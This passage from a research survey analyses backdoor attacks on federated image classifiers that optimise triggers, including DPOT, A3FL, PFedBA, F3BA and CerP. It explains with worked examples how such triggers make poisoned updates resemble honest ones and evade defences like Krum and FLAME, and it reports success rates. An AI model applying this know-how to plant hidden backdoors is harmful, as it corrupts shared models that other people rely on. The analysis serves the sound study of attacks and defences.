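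Splitting the trigger did not hide the updates either. With the compact layout on CIFAR-10, Multi-Krum accepted 5.2% of malicious updates trained on the whole trigger and 3.6% of those trained on pieces. FLAME accepted 21.8% and 16.6%, respectively. Smaller pieces don't help much because a client that trains on one piece still relabels its images, while the model still classifies them by their content. The model's error on those images is therefore as large as before, and much of the resulting change to the weights remains. To reduce that error before training starts, the attacker has to choose a pattern that the current model already tends to associate with the target label.

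## How optimising the trigger makes a poisoned update resemble an honest one

Zhang and colleagues' DPOT attack searches for a trigger that already makes the current model output the target label, or come close to it. Because the model's errors on examples with this trigger are small, training on them changes the weights little, and the client's update comes mostly from its clean data.

### What the attacker may change

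Zhang and colleagues assume that trusted hardware enforces honest training on every client. This hardware provides a trusted execution environment, an area of a processor that other software on the same machine cannot read or alter. It can also prove to a remote computer which code it is running (attestation), so a server could check that each client trains with the prescribed program and settings. The attacker then cannot scale its update, change the learning rate or add a penalty that keeps the update close to normal, but it can still read the global model and alter its own clients' training examples.

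Attestation covers only the code, so an attacker can still tamper with the data. Rieger and colleagues describe the same gap in CrowdGuard, where clients use trusted hardware to inspect one another's models. A malicious client can feed falsified data to its own sealed program and get a false verdict even though the code ran correctly. CrowdGuard makes it optional to run training inside the hardware too, because this protects the training data but takes more computation. Its attacker may change the training procedure and edit weights by hand, so it has more freedom than DPOT's attacker.

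An attacker with full control of its clients could also run DPOT. The assumption about hardware shows how little control the attack needs, and it means that any concealment has to come from the choice of trigger. But the attacker must be able to read the global model to search for a trigger, so hardware that hid the weights during training would prevent the search.

### A trigger that the current model nearly obeys

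Ordinary training holds the examples fixed and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. DPOT holds the weights at $w_t$, the current global model, and adjusts the trigger:

$$\min_{\varphi}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(f_{w_t}(\varphi(x_i)),\, \tau\big).$$

Here $x_1, \dots, x_N$ are images that the attacker holds, and the trigger may cover only a limited number of pixels. The attacker then uses this trigger for ordinary data poisoning.

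DPOT's objective includes no honest updates, distances or aggregation rule, so the attacker computes the same trigger whether the server uses Krum, a median or FLAME. An attacker who instead penalises whatever the server's detector flags must know or guess what the detector measures. In DPOT, the low loss is supposed to make the poisoned update similar to honest ones.

Before anyone has poisoned the model, DPOT's search for a trigger is close to the search for a universal adversarial perturbation, which is one pattern that makes an unpoisoned model misclassify most inputs to which it is added. DPOT adds two conditions: the pattern must fit into a few pixels, and the wrong answer must always be the target label.

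### Why low loss makes the poisoned part of the gradient small

Zhang and colleagues use linear regression to argue that a lower loss on triggered examples makes the malicious gradient more similar to an honest one. In this setting, each triggered example's gradient is twice the input times the model's error. If the trigger makes every error zero, the gradient on the triggered examples, $g_{\text{trig}}$, is also zero. The malicious gradient $(1-\alpha)\,g_{\text{clean}} + \alpha\, g_{\text{trig}}$ then reduces to $(1-\alpha)\,g_{\text{clean}}$, which has the same direction as the honest gradient but is shorter.

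Errors that are small but not zero give a weaker guarantee. Pixel values are bounded, so no triggered input is longer than some number $R$. If $\ell$ is the average squared error on triggered examples, then

$$\lVert g_{\text{trig}} \rVert \le 2R\sqrt{\ell}.$$

Lowering the loss therefore lowers the greatest possible length of the poisoned part. What this does to the direction depends on how long the clean part is. Let

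$$\rho = \frac{\alpha\,\lVert g_{\text{trig}} \rVert}{(1-\alpha)\,\lVert g_{\text{clean}} \rVert}.$$

If $\rho$ is below 1, the cosine similarity between the malicious and honest gradients is at least $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, whatever the direction of $g_{\text{trig}}$. If $\rho$ is 1 or more, the two gradients may be perpendicular or opposed. The bound therefore covers triggers whose loss is already close to zero, but it does not imply that every reduction in loss brings the gradients closer together.

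### Two weights and one trigger value

Take a linear model with weights $(0.5, 1)$. The clean input is $(1, 0)$ and its correct output is 1. The model gives 0.5, so the error is −0.5 and the clean gradient is $(-1, 0)$. The attacker controls the second coordinate. It sets this to $v$, which makes the triggered input $(1, v)$, and wants the output −1. The model's output is $0.5 + v$, so the error is $1.5 + v$ and the triggered example's gradient is

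$$g_{\text{trig}} = 2(1.5+v)\,(1,\, v).$$

Half of the malicious client's examples are poisoned ($\alpha = 0.5$), which gives the gradient

$$g_{\text{mal}} = \big(1+v,\; v(1.5+v)\big).$$

The table compares this with the honest gradient for several trigger values.

| Trigger value $v$ | Output | Loss on triggered input | Length of $g_{\text{trig}}$ | Cosine with honest gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
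| 0.5 | 1.0 | 4.00 | 4.47 | −0.83 |
| −1 | −0.5 | 0.25 | 1.41 | 0.00 |
| −1.4 | −0.9 | 0.01 | 0.34 | 0.94 |
| −1.5 | −1.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| −2 | −1.5 | 0.25 | 2.24 | 0.71 |
| −3 | −2.5 | 2.25 | 9.49 | 0.41 |

A fixed trigger of 0.5 pushes the model's output away from the attacker's target, so the client has to train the model to reverse its answer, and the client's gradient points almost opposite to the honest one. As the trigger value $v$ falls towards −1.5, the loss shrinks to almost nothing and the two gradients line up. At $v = -1.4$ they are 19 degrees apart, and honest updates could easily differ from one another by that much.

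The relation between loss and similarity changes past −1.5. The loss is the same at −1 and −2, but the cosine is 0 at −1 and 0.71 at −2. At −3 the loss is nine times that at −1, yet the cosine is higher, at 0.41. When the output overshoots the target, the triggered example pushes the first weight upwards, as the clean example does.

Squared error increases when the output overshoots the target, whereas a classifier's loss does not increase when it becomes very sure of the target label. But even without overshoot, a trigger with a higher loss can have a higher cosine. For example, the input could have a third coordinate with weight 2, again zero in the clean input. If the attacker sets the second coordinate to −1.3, the loss is 0.04 and the cosine is 0.76. If the attacker leaves the second coordinate unchanged and sets the third to −0.625, the loss is higher, at 0.0625, but the cosine is also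 higher, at 0.85. This can happen because the loss depends only on the size of the error, whereas the gradient also depends on the values that the trigger puts into the input.

A server can also measure a gradient's length and its distance from other gradients. At $v = -1.5$ the malicious gradient points in exactly the same direction as the honest one but is half as long, because half the examples contribute nothing, and the distance between the two is 0.5. At $v = -1.6$ the loss is slightly above zero, but the distance is smaller, at 0.43. A rule based on angles, such as FoolsGold, would therefore rank these two triggers differently from one based on distances, such as Krum. Norm clipping would not change either malicious gradient, since neither is longer than an honest one.

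### Choosing the places and then the values

Pixel values have limits. If $v$ cannot go below −1, the cosine in the two-weight example is 0 at $v = -1$ and negative at every higher value, so optimising the trigger at that position cannot produce an aligned gradient.

A better position may remove the obstacle. If the trigger can use the third coordinate, whose weight is 2, a value of −0.75 brings the output to exactly −1 and stays within the limit. DPOT therefore first ranks pixel positions by how strongly the loss responds to a change there, and keeps as many as the trigger may cover. It then adjusts the values at those positions to reduce the loss.

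In the linear model, the loss changes with coordinate $j$ at the rate $2e\beta_j$, where $e$ is the current error and $\beta_j$ is that coordinate's weight. Ranking positions by sensitivity therefore means ranking them by the size of their weights. At the positions with the largest weights, a smaller change in the input is enough to move the output, and the smaller input values also reduce the size of any remaining gradient. A fixed patch in the corner of an image has neither advantage unless the model happens to rely on that corner.

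For a deep network, this ranking is only a rough guide, because a pixel's influence depends on the values of the other pixels and can change once the attacker alters them. The positions that matter most individually on the unaltered images may therefore not be the best set to alter together. The search can still find a trigger with low loss, but it isn't guaranteed to find the one with the lowest.

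A single trigger must also work on many images. Suppose the two-weight model meets the clean inputs $(1, 0)$ and $(3, 0)$, which give outputs of 0.5 and 1.5. The best common trigger value is −2, which brings the outputs to −1.5 and −0.5, one 0.5 below the target of −1 and the other 0.5 above it. These errors cancel in the gradient for the trigger's own weight, but not in the gradient for the first weight, where the larger input counts for more. The average gradient is therefore $(1, 0)$, and training would lower the first weight, on which the clean task depends. So even the best possible trigger can leave the poisoned part of the update visible. This is less of a problem in classification, because a pattern strong enough for the most resistant image can also work on the others.

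### Renewing the trigger every round

A trigger that suits the current model may not suit the next one. Suppose that honest training raises the first weight in the example from 0.5 to 0.8. The old trigger value of −1.5 now gives −0.7 instead of −1. A client that kept using it would have a gradient whose cosine similarity to the honest one is −0.22. Lowering the value to −1.8 brings the cosine similarity back to 1.

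DPOT therefore computes a new trigger in each round from the global model that the server has just sent out. The malicious clients' backdoor objective changes with the global model, whereas in attacks with a fixed trigger they keep training towards the same pattern.

In the example, renewing the trigger may not preserve perfect alignment. As the model gets better at the clean task, its first weight approaches 1 and the required trigger value approaches −2. If the limit on pixel values lies between −1.5 and −2, perfect alignment is possible at first but not later. Real networks need not behave this way, but renewing the trigger can keep the loss low only while some permitted pattern still produces a low loss on the latest model.

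A poisoned update also becomes harder to conceal as the model improves on the clean task, because the clean gradient shrinks. Suppose the model has its original weights, but the correct output for the clean input is 0.55 instead of 1, so the model is almost right. The trigger at −1.4 still has a loss of 0.01, but its cosine falls from 0.94 to −0.34, because the same small poisoned gradient now outweighs a clean gradient of length 0.1. Data heterogeneity weakens this effect, because a single client's clean gradient can remain long even when the honest gradients nearly cancel on average.

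### From linear regression to deep networks

The formal argument covers only linear regression. For neural networks, Zhang and colleagues rely on experiments that measure their attack's success against several aggregation rules.

Part of the argument does carry over. Classifiers usually train with cross-entropy, a loss that depends on the probability the model gives to the correct label. For one triggered example, the chain rule gives the gradient

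$$g = J^{\top}(p - u_\tau),$$

where $p$ lists the predicted probabilities, $u_\tau$ has a 1 for the target label and 0 for every other, and $J$ records how strongly each class score responds to each weight. The bracket is again an error. If the model gives the target label a probability of 0.01, the error has a length of at least 0.99. At a probability of 0.9 the length is at most 0.14. For the same $J$, a trigger that raises the probability this far removes most of the force behind the poisoned gradient. Cross-entropy never drops quite to zero, so perfect alignment is a limit that the attacker can approach.

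In linear regression, the input takes the place of $J$ and has a known bound on its size, but in a deep network $J$ depends on the weights and the trigger. A trigger that lowers the error could also increase $J$, leaving a longer gradient than expected. Low loss therefore guarantees a short gradient only if something also bounds $J$.

*Deep Learning on a Data Diet* (2021) nonetheless found that, for ordinary images, the length of an example's error approximates the length of its gradient well within the first few epochs (passes through the data). Using errors to choose which examples to leave out also made it possible to remove half the training images from CIFAR-10, and a quarter from the harder CIFAR-100, without any loss of test accuracy. Zhang and colleagues started their attack on CIFAR-10 in the first round, so at least the beginning of the attack falls in a comparable phase of training.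 However, the measurements concern clean images, and a trigger chosen by searching through the model's sensitivities could behave differently.

Even a trigger that starts with zero loss has some loss after the client's first training step, because the clean examples move the weights. In the original example with $v = -1.5$, a step of size 0.2 raises the first weight to 0.6. The triggered output is then −0.9, so the triggered example has an error and a gradient again. After a second step of the same size, the client's whole update is $(0.16, 0.03)$, which is about 11 degrees from the $(0.32, 0)$ that an honest client would send.

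That deviation is small, but in a neural network it can grow over several passes through the data. Whether a filter catches it depends on how much the honest updates differ from one another, which the regression argument does not cover.

### Perfect concealment leaves nothing to learn

The gradient that makes the attacker detectable is also the one that trains the backdoor into the model. At $v = -1.5$ in the example, the triggered input produces no gradient, so a single training step on it does nothing to strengthen the backdoor. *Deep Learning on a Data Diet* gives similar evidence for networks, where the images that could be left out of training were those with small errors.

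A useful trigger therefore has to work almost completely on the current model but leave a little error for training to remove. At $v = -1.4$ the model's output is 0.1 short of the target. The poisoned gradient is about 13 times shorter than at $v = 0.5$, but the error that training has to remove is 20 times smaller. Each small training step on the triggered examples removes a fixed share of the remaining error, and in this example that share is larger at −1.4 than at 0.5. A shorter gradient therefore doesn't necessarily make the backdoor take longer to install.

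Attack success rate (ASR) measures only whether the model ranks the target label first, so training can still strengthen a backdoor whose trigger already succeeds. If the trigger gives the target label a probability of 0.6, the attack counts as a success, but the model's error on that input is at least 0.4 and training can still increase its confidence. The added confidence may matter later, when other clients' updates shift the model. However, the more error the attacker leaves for training to remove, the more conspicuous the update is.

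Poisoned examples can have an effect even if the trigger starts out perfect. In the two-step calculation, the malicious client's own model ends with an output of −0.885 on the triggered input, against −0.68 for the honest client's model. About a third of the difference comes from the triggered example's gradient, which becomes nonzero once clean training weakens the trigger. The rest arises because the malicious client's batch has fewer clean examples, so it learns the clean task more slowly. Poisoning thus partly preserves a weakness that honest training would reduce. Averaging with honest updates then dilutes this effect.

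Later work disagrees about whether this is enough for a lasting backdoor. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* that a trigger which acts like an adversarial perturbation may only push inputs across a decision boundary the model already has, without the model learning a separate association between trigger and label. Honest updates can then weaken the effect by moving the boundary. They offer this as an intuition, and it fits the example, where the old trigger weakened when honest training changed the first weight. It applies less directly to an attacker who can renew the trigger, since a new pattern can exploit the new boundary. An attacker who loses access to the global model can no longer do this and has to rely on the last trigger.

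*SPA* (2025) views such triggers more favourably. The attack trains the model to represent triggered inputs internally much as it represents normal members of the target class. This makes a malicious client's model behave more like an honest one, but it also weakens the backdoor, especially with a fixed trigger, whose features often conflict with those of the target class. An optimised trigger reduces the conflict because it uses a weakness already present in the global model, which *SPA* calls a "natural backdoor". Training can then absorb the trigger's features into the model's normal representation of the target class. *SPA* therefore treats the existing weakness as a starting point for learning, whereas Wang and colleagues warn that it may replace learning.

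With the same low initial loss, a backdoor may last or fade. The loss measures how well the trigger works before the client trains, not which weights will carry the backdoor afterwards. According to *Coupled Trigger Optimization and Vulnerable Parameter Alignment for Persistent Backdoor Attacks*, a backdoor lasts if its effect resides in parameters that further training tends to preserve. DPOT's objective does not select for such parameters, but its trigger may still end up relying on them, because honest clients will keep any feature that they also need.

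If a trigger works nearly as well before poisoning as after it, its high attack success rate is little evidence of what the malicious updates contributed. Zhang and colleagues therefore also tested their optimised triggers without any poisoned clients.

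## Other objectives for optimising a trigger

DPOT searches for a trigger with a low loss on the current global model. Other attacks optimise the trigger for different properties, such as surviving further training or matching honest gradients. Some also change how the malicious client trains, which can strengthen the attack but requires more control over the client.

### Surviving later changes to the global model

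A3FL, which Zhang, Jia and colleagues published in 2023, prepares for the rounds in which the compromised client is absent. It assumes the worst case, in which honest training specifically removes the backdoor. The attacker makes a copy of the global model and trains the copy to give triggered images their correct labels. It then looks for a trigger that works on both models:

$$\min_{\varphi}\; \mathbb{E}_x\Big[L\big(f_{w_t}(\varphi(x)),\tau\big)+\lambda\,L\big(f_{w'_t}(\varphi(x)),\tau\big)\Big].$$

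Here $w'_t$ are the weights of the copy, and $\lambda$ sets how much the copy counts. The copy stays with the attacker, so the malicious client can still train normally on its poisoned data. Honest clients never see the trigger, so they don't train against it. A3FL therefore optimises the trigger against a harsher change than the model will usually undergo, and possibly a different kind.

Qin, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *DOPA*, imitate ordinary honest training instead. They argue that a trigger fitted to a single global model often fails later, because that model is only a temporary average of clients moving in different directions. Their attacker makes several copies of the global model and trains each briefly on a different part of its own data, with a different learning rate. The copies drift apart, much as honest clients' models do. The attacker then minimises the expected loss over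 all the copies $f_k$:

$$\min_{\varphi}\; \mathbb{E}_{k}\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[L\big(f_k(\varphi(x)),\tau\big)\big].$$

At each step of the search, the attacker computes the change that would improve the trigger on each copy. If these changes are similar, the attacker takes a longer step, since a change that helps on all the copies is less likely to depend on the peculiarities of one. The method gives more weight to copies on which the trigger already works well, so it favours easy cases, whereas A3FL optimises the trigger for a hard one. The simulation also uses only the attacker's own data, so an attacker with images of only two classes can't reproduce how clients with the other eight would train.

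Qin and colleagues' attacker reads the global model, as DPOT's does, although they call it "black-box". It controls one client out of 100 for 50 rounds, and the server selects that client about five times. On CIFAR-10 with mildly uneven data, the ASR was 99.1% under FLAME, 99.9% under the median and 100% under the trimmed mean. It was 42.8% under Krum and 46.0% under FLTrust, in which the server compares updates with one it computes from a small clean dataset. With extremely uneven data, the ASR under the median fell to 76.3%, while most of the other results hardly changed.

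In the same tests, A3FL with one malicious client reached 99.2% under plain averaging but 8.1% under FLAME. *SPA* also tests A3FL with one malicious client, but reports 98.9% without a defence and 98.6% under FLAME. The attack lasted 100 rounds in *SPA* instead of 50, which gave the client about ten opportunities instead of five. That could matter more against a filter than against averaging. The two versions of FLAME may also differ in their settings. A single figure for A3FL under FLAME is therefore hard to interpret without the set-up.

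Qin and colleagues also tracked their backdoor for 2,000 rounds, attacking only in the first 50. The ASR stayed near 100% under FoolsGold and the geometric median (RFA), and the attack remained effective for up to 1,200 rounds under the trimmed mean. This is unusually long for a backdoor planted with about five poisoned updates. A trigger that exploits a lasting weakness of ordinary models would give the same results, so persistence alone does not prove that the model learned a durable backdoor.

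### Resembling the target class

A triggered image may attract less attention inside the network if the network represents it like a normal image of the target class. Two attacks from 2023 pursue this with a trigger generator, a small neural network that produces a different faint pattern for each image. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, in *IBA*, and *FTA* both train the generator $G$ with essentially the same objective:

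$$\min_{G}\; \sum_i L\big(f_w(x_i + G(x_i)),\,\tau\big)\quad\text{with}\quad \lVert G(x_i)\rVert \le \varepsilon .$$

IBA limits the change to any single pixel, and FTA limits the overall magnitude of the pattern. Like DPOT, both attacks optimise the trigger only to make the model predict the target label, with no term for resemblance. They allow a faint trigger across the whole image, while DPOT allows a strong one confined to a few pixels.

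*FTA* explains why resemblance should follow anyway. A fixed patch produces features the network has not seen before, so the last layers must learn a new mapping from those features to the target label. This requires unusual weight changes, especially in the final layer, which held 62% of the parameters in one of the networks the paper considers. If a trigger instead produces features that the target class already has, the network can reuse its existing mapping.

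To check this, the paper plots the internal features of 1,000 clean and 100 triggered images in two dimensions. With a fixed patch, the triggered images form a separate cluster, whereas with FTA they overlap with the target class. FTA's malicious updates were also closer in direction to honest ones. But the plots come from models that the attacks had already poisoned, so some of the overlap may result from training on the triggered images. The direction of the updates is better evidence that they are stealthy, because the server can measure it.

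Making the trigger fainter can also weaken the attack. As *FTA* lowered the limit on the pattern's length, the ASR eventually fell close to zero on CIFAR-10, Tiny-ImageNet (a set of small photographs in 200 classes) and FEMNIST. On the greyscale datasets, the attack needed noise that people could still easily see.

IBA begins with a strong pattern and weakens it gradually. At first, the client sends clean updates while the generator learns to fool the client's own model. Once the generator reaches 85% success, the client starts training on triggered images, and the limit on how much each pixel can change shrinks from 0.3 to 0.05. The attacker retrains the generator every 20 to 50 rounds to keep up with the global model. On CIFAR-10, the basic attack reached 98.0% under RFA, 79.5% under Multi-Krum and 27.1% under Krum.

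Nguyen and colleagues then limited how far the poisoned model could move from the global one, which raised the result to 97.2% under Multi-Krum and 50.3% under Krum. The trigger alone had therefore left a difference that distance-based rules could detect, and constraining the weights directly removed part of it.

*SPA* explicitly trains for resemblance by replacing the malicious client's usual loss with two terms. The first pulls the features of triggered images towards those of target-class images. The second keeps the features of clean images close to those that the global model gives them, to preserve main-task accuracy. The attack compares two sets of features using the sliced Wasserstein distance, which projects them onto many random directions and measures how much the two distributions differ along each one. The trigger search still uses the target label, and adds the condition that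 the trigger should barely change the features of images already in the target class.

With one malicious client selected about ten times, SPA reached 99.96% under Multi-Krum and 99.92% under FLAME on CIFAR-10, while a fixed trigger with ordinary training stayed below 1% under both. A3FL, which has no feature alignment, reached 96.0% and 98.6% in the same tests, so optimising the trigger was enough for most of the gain over a fixed trigger. Feature alignment made a larger difference against BackdoorIndicator, a defence that plants its own test task to expose backdoors. SPA reached 98.3% against it and A3FL reached 53.9%.

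### Matching the honest gradient

PFedBA aims directly at the similarity that DPOT expects to get from a low loss. Lyu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Lurking in the shadows*, designed it for personalised federated learning, where each client adapts the shared model to its own data. The attacker has to get its backdoor past the server and then past honest training on each client. For every image it holds, it compares the gradient of the triggered version, labelled with the target, with the gradient of the clean version under its true label:

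$$\min_{\varphi}\; \sum_i \big\lVert \nabla_w L\big(f_w(\varphi(x_i)),\tau\big) - \nabla_w L\big(f_w(x_i),y_i\big)\big\rVert .$$

In its first round, the attack optimises the trigger by minimising the ordinary loss on triggered images, then refines it with the gradient objective. In later rounds, it starts from the previous trigger and uses only the gradient objective. The malicious clients then train normally on a mixture of clean and triggered images.

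Similar gradients make a poisoned update harder to recognise, and they could also help the backdoor last. When an honest client takes a small step of size $\eta$ along its own gradient $g_{\text{clean}}$, the loss on triggered inputs changes by about

$$-\eta\; g_{\text{trig}}^{\top}\, g_{\text{clean}} .$$

If the clean and triggered gradients point in similar directions, an honest client's training step makes the backdoor stronger. Lyu and colleagues rely on this effect to carry the backdoor through personalisation. This approximation holds only for small steps, and the honest gradient belongs to another client, whose data the attacker has not seen. The effect also shrinks late in training, when the clean gradients are nearly zero. Matching them then mostly means keeping the triggered gradient small, which is close to what DPOT does.

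The experiments used 100 clients, 10 of them malicious, and an 8 × 8 pixel trigger in the centre of CIFAR-10 images. Honest clients fine-tuned the shared model for five epochs before the test. Without a defence, PFedBA still worked on 98.7% of triggered images, compared with 43.7% for a fixed trigger. With Multi-Krum on the server, PFedBA worked on 98.0% and the fixed trigger on 34.5%.

Both parts of the objective mattered. On Fashion-MNIST, with clients that keep their own final layer, the ASR under FLAME exceeded 87% with both parts but stayed below 27% without gradient matching. In another personalisation scheme, under Multi-Krum, it exceeded 89% with both parts but stayed below 11% without the initial search for a low loss. The search for matching gradients seems to need to start from a trigger that already works reasonably well.

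### Optimising the trigger and the weights together

An attacker who controls the whole client can adjust the model to suit the trigger as well as the trigger to suit the model. In F3BA, Fang and Chen (2023), in *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning*, edit the weights directly. The client ranks weights by how much they matter to the main task, which it estimates from their size and their latest change. It takes the least important 1% or so in each layer and flips the signs of those that would dampen the network's response to the trigger. Meanwhile it adjusts the trigger to make the first layer respond as differently as possible to triggered and clean images:

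$$\max_{\varphi}\; \big\lVert a_1(\varphi(x)) - a_1(x)\big\rVert^2 ,$$

where $a_1$ is the output of the first layer. A strong response is not yet tied to any label, so the client then trains on clean and triggered images to link it to the target. The training loss can include a penalty for moving far from the global model.

The aim of this trigger search is almost the opposite of the one FTA describes. F3BA makes triggered images stand out inside the network and relies on editing few weights to keep the update inconspicuous. This approach works well against the robust learning rate, which reverses the step for weights on which clients disagree. Fang and Chen found that the share of reversed weights under F3BA was hardly different from that in a round without an attack, whereas a split fixed trigger raised it considerably.

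They also measured how much each component adds against a defence that clips the global model and adds noise to it. After 50 rounds on Tiny-ImageNet, training on a fixed trigger gave 50.8%, flipping signs raised this to 71.4%, and optimising the trigger raised it to 98.8%. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 87.0%, 88.9% and 99.0%. Optimising the trigger added more than flipping signs on both datasets.

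Bulyan resisted F3BA better. It first selects updates as Krum does, then keeps only the values near the middle for each weight. With 2 malicious clients out of 20, the ASR on CIFAR-10 was about 10% after 100 rounds, roughly what guessing would give. With 4 malicious clients, it was 61.2%. Bulyan requires at least $4f+3$ clients to tolerate $f$ attackers, so 20 clients should be enough for 4. This condition is designed to limit how far attackers can move the model, but it evidently did not rule out a backdoor. Bulyan also lowered accuracy from 71.7% to 61.0% when there was no attack.

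CerP starts from a pattern chosen by the attacker and lets it change only slightly. Lyu, Han and colleagues, in *Poisoning with Cerberus*, combine the losses on clean and triggered data with two penalties:

$$L_{\text{clean}} + L_{\text{trig}} + \lambda_1 \sum_i \lVert w^i - w^i_{\text{clean}}\rVert + \lambda_2 \sum_{i,j}\cos(w^i, w^j).$$

The sums run over the malicious clients. The first penalty keeps each poisoned model $w^i$ near the model the same client would have trained without the trigger, to evade distance-based rules. The second penalty makes the malicious models differ from one another, because FoolsGold penalises clients with similar updates. The attackers have to share their models during the round to compute the second penalty.

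Lyu and colleagues analysed how much a backdoor must change the weights. They define $\epsilon$ as the extra change to a triggered image that would make a clean model give the same output as the poisoned one. Near convergence, the change in each layer's weights has a lower bound proportional to the length of $\epsilon$. A backdoor can therefore leave the weights unchanged only if $\epsilon$ is zero, which means that the clean model already responds to the trigger as the poisoned one does. They considered this difficult to achieve in practice. DPOT and PFedBA, published a year later, optimise triggers to come close to it.

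On CIFAR-100, with up to 4 malicious clients among the 20 selected, CerP reached an ASR of 92.3% under the median, compared with 60.3% for a fixed trigger. Under Krum, the fixed trigger already reached 89.0%, and CerP added less than two points. On a dataset of loan records, CerP reached 99.98% under Krum but 0% when the trigger stayed fixed, while removing the distance penalty made no difference. On Fashion-MNIST, the attack depended on both trigger tuning and the distance penalty. Under Krum, it reached 64.7% without trigger tuning and 62.5% without the distance penalty, compared with 94.8% when only the penalty on similar models was removed.

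The narrow limit on the trigger weakened CerP in the later PFedBA experiments. With ordinary fine-tuning and Multi-Krum on CIFAR-10, CerP reached 34.9% and PFedBA 98.0%. Lyu and colleagues attribute PFedBA's advantage partly to its freedom to change the trigger much more.

*Coupled Trigger Optimization and Vulnerable Parameter Alignment for Persistent Backdoor Attacks* (ICML 2026) also treats trigger and weights as one problem, but its aim is to make the backdoor persist. Its attack, CTO-VPA, tries to make the backdoor rely on parameters that further training will preserve. F3BA instead chooses unimportant weights, though both attacks try to keep honest updates from overwriting the backdoor.

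SABLE, another attack from 2026, uses natural-looking objects as triggers and a loss that accounts for the server's aggregation rule. Such objects are less suspicious than a square of odd pixels, but the attacker has less freedom to shape them. The attacker may therefore have to compensate for a weaker trigger, and this loss is one way to do so, though it requires knowing or guessing the aggregation rule.

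### Separating the backdoor from the main task

The 2025 attack by Wang, Wang and colleagues optimises its trigger to make the backdoor task as distinct as possible from the main task, unlike attacks that align the two. The aim is to stop honest training from diluting the backdoor by moving the decision boundaries it relies on. PFedBA is based on the opposite expectation, that honest training will reinforce a backdoor aligned with the main task.

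To first order, an honest step strengthens the backdoor if the triggered and honest gradients point in similar directions, and weakens it if they point in opposite ones. The step has no first-order effect if the two tasks use different weights, or if the trigger already works perfectly and so has no gradient of its own. In the second case the backdoor's loss is already at its minimum, so any honest step that changes the model's answer to the trigger still weakens the backdoor.

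The two-weight model used earlier to explain DPOT illustrates the difference. Its weights are $(0.5, 1)$, the clean input is $(1, 0)$ with a correct output of 1, and the attacker wants an output of $-1$. Honest training raises the first weight towards 1 and leaves the second unchanged. A trigger value of −1.5 in the second coordinate gives the lowest loss, while −1.63 brings the triggered gradient closest to the honest one. For a separated trigger, suppose the attacker may also overwrite the first coordinate, and sets it to 0 and the second to −1. The table shows the model's output on each triggered input as honest training proceeds.

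| Triggered input | First weight 0.5 | First weight 0.8 | First weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest loss, $(1, -1.5)$ | −1.00 | −0.70 | −0.50 |
| Closest gradient, $(1, -1.63)$ | −1.13 | −0.83 | −0.63 |
| Separated, $(0, -1)$ | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

The trigger with the closest gradient overshoots the target, so honest training improves it at first. It then weakens as fast as the lowest-loss trigger, but from a better position. The separated trigger keeps working because it no longer depends on the weight that honest clients change.

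In this case the separated backdoor needs no training, since the model already gives the target output for $(0, -1)$. Now suppose that pixel values can't go below −0.5. The output is then −0.5, and the malicious client has to train the second weight from 1 to 2 to reach the target. No honest client changes that weight. If half of the malicious client's data are poisoned, its gradient starts out 27 degrees from the honest gradient. A separated backdoor can last because honest clients don't change its weights, but for the same reason any training it needs is easier to notice.

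The experiments support parts of both positions. PFedBA's 98.7% after five epochs of clean fine-tuning is direct evidence that honest training does not have to erase an aligned backdoor, although this is a short period compared with the hundreds of rounds that may follow an attack. PFedBA without gradient matching only minimised the loss on triggered images, and its weak results fit the warning from Wang and colleagues. But a filter was also active in those tests, so the backdoor may have failed because the server rejected the updates rather than because honest training diluted it.

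IBA appears to support alignment, since its trigger resembles an adversarial perturbation and its backdoor lasted. On CIFAR-10, the backdoor kept 95% of its peak success 250 rounds after the attack ended, compared with 61% for a split fixed trigger. But in that test, Nguyen and colleagues also confined the poisoned changes to weights that honest clients rarely update. The attack therefore combined separation in the weights with a trigger that exploits what the model already knows, and it is unclear from this result which of the two made the backdoor last.

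*SPA* reports that its backdoor still worked 1,000 rounds after the attacker left, whereas conventional ones typically faded within 100 to 200. This persistence is also hard to attribute to the trigger alone, because the attacker's client had merged the trigger's features with those of the target class, which honest clients preserve as they train. DOPA is the best evidence that a trigger alone can make a backdoor persist, because it uses ordinary data poisoning, but part of that persistence may come from a weakness that the poisoning did not create.

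A trigger chosen only for its low loss therefore risks being diluted, but alignment does not always lead to dilution. Dilution depends on whether honest clients preserve the features and weights that the trigger uses.

### Which attacks fit the trusted-hardware setting

An attack can still work when the clients have trusted hardware if all it does is search for a trigger outside the protected program and then feed that program poisoned data. The threat models in these papers often give the attacker full control of the client, even when the attack doesn't use it, so the table sorts eight attacks by what their malicious clients actually do.

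| Attack | What the trigger search aims for | Local training | Data poisoning enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A3FL | Success on the global model and on a copy trained to unlearn the trigger | Ordinary | Yes |
| DOPA | Success across simulated client models | Ordinary, if the number of passes matches the server's setting | Yes |
| FTA | Target label, with a faint pattern for each image | Ordinary | Yes |
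| IBA | Target label, with a faint pattern for each image | Ordinary in the basic version; stronger versions restrict or scale the weight changes | Basic version only |
| PFedBA | Low loss, then gradients close to those of clean images | Ordinary | Yes |
| SPA | Target label, with little change to target-class features | Replaces the loss with feature alignment | No |
| F3BA | Strong response in the first layer | Flips the signs of selected weights before training | No |
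| CerP | Low loss, close to a chosen starting pattern | Adds penalties on distance and similarity | No |

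## How optimised triggers perform against aggregation defences

The proof that a low-loss trigger hides a poisoned update covers only linear regression, so the evidence for DPOT comes from experiments. Zhang and colleagues tested DPOT on four image datasets, including CIFAR-10 and FEMNIST, against nine aggregation rules. Each experiment had 50 to 100 clients, all of which took part in every round. About 5% of the clients were malicious and poisoned half of their data.

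When every client participates in every round, honest clients get no rounds without the attacker in which to erase the backdoor. But the attacker's share of the updates also stays small and constant, whereas random client sampling would occasionally give it an unusually large share.

### DPOT's results by aggregation rule

On CIFAR-10, DPOT's attack success rate (ASR) at the end of training was 100% under the median, the trimmed mean and the geometric median (RFA). It was lower under two stricter rules: 59.8% under FLAME, which clusters and clips updates, and 62.3% under FLAIR, which gives less weight to clients whose updates reverse the model's recent direction to an unusual degree.

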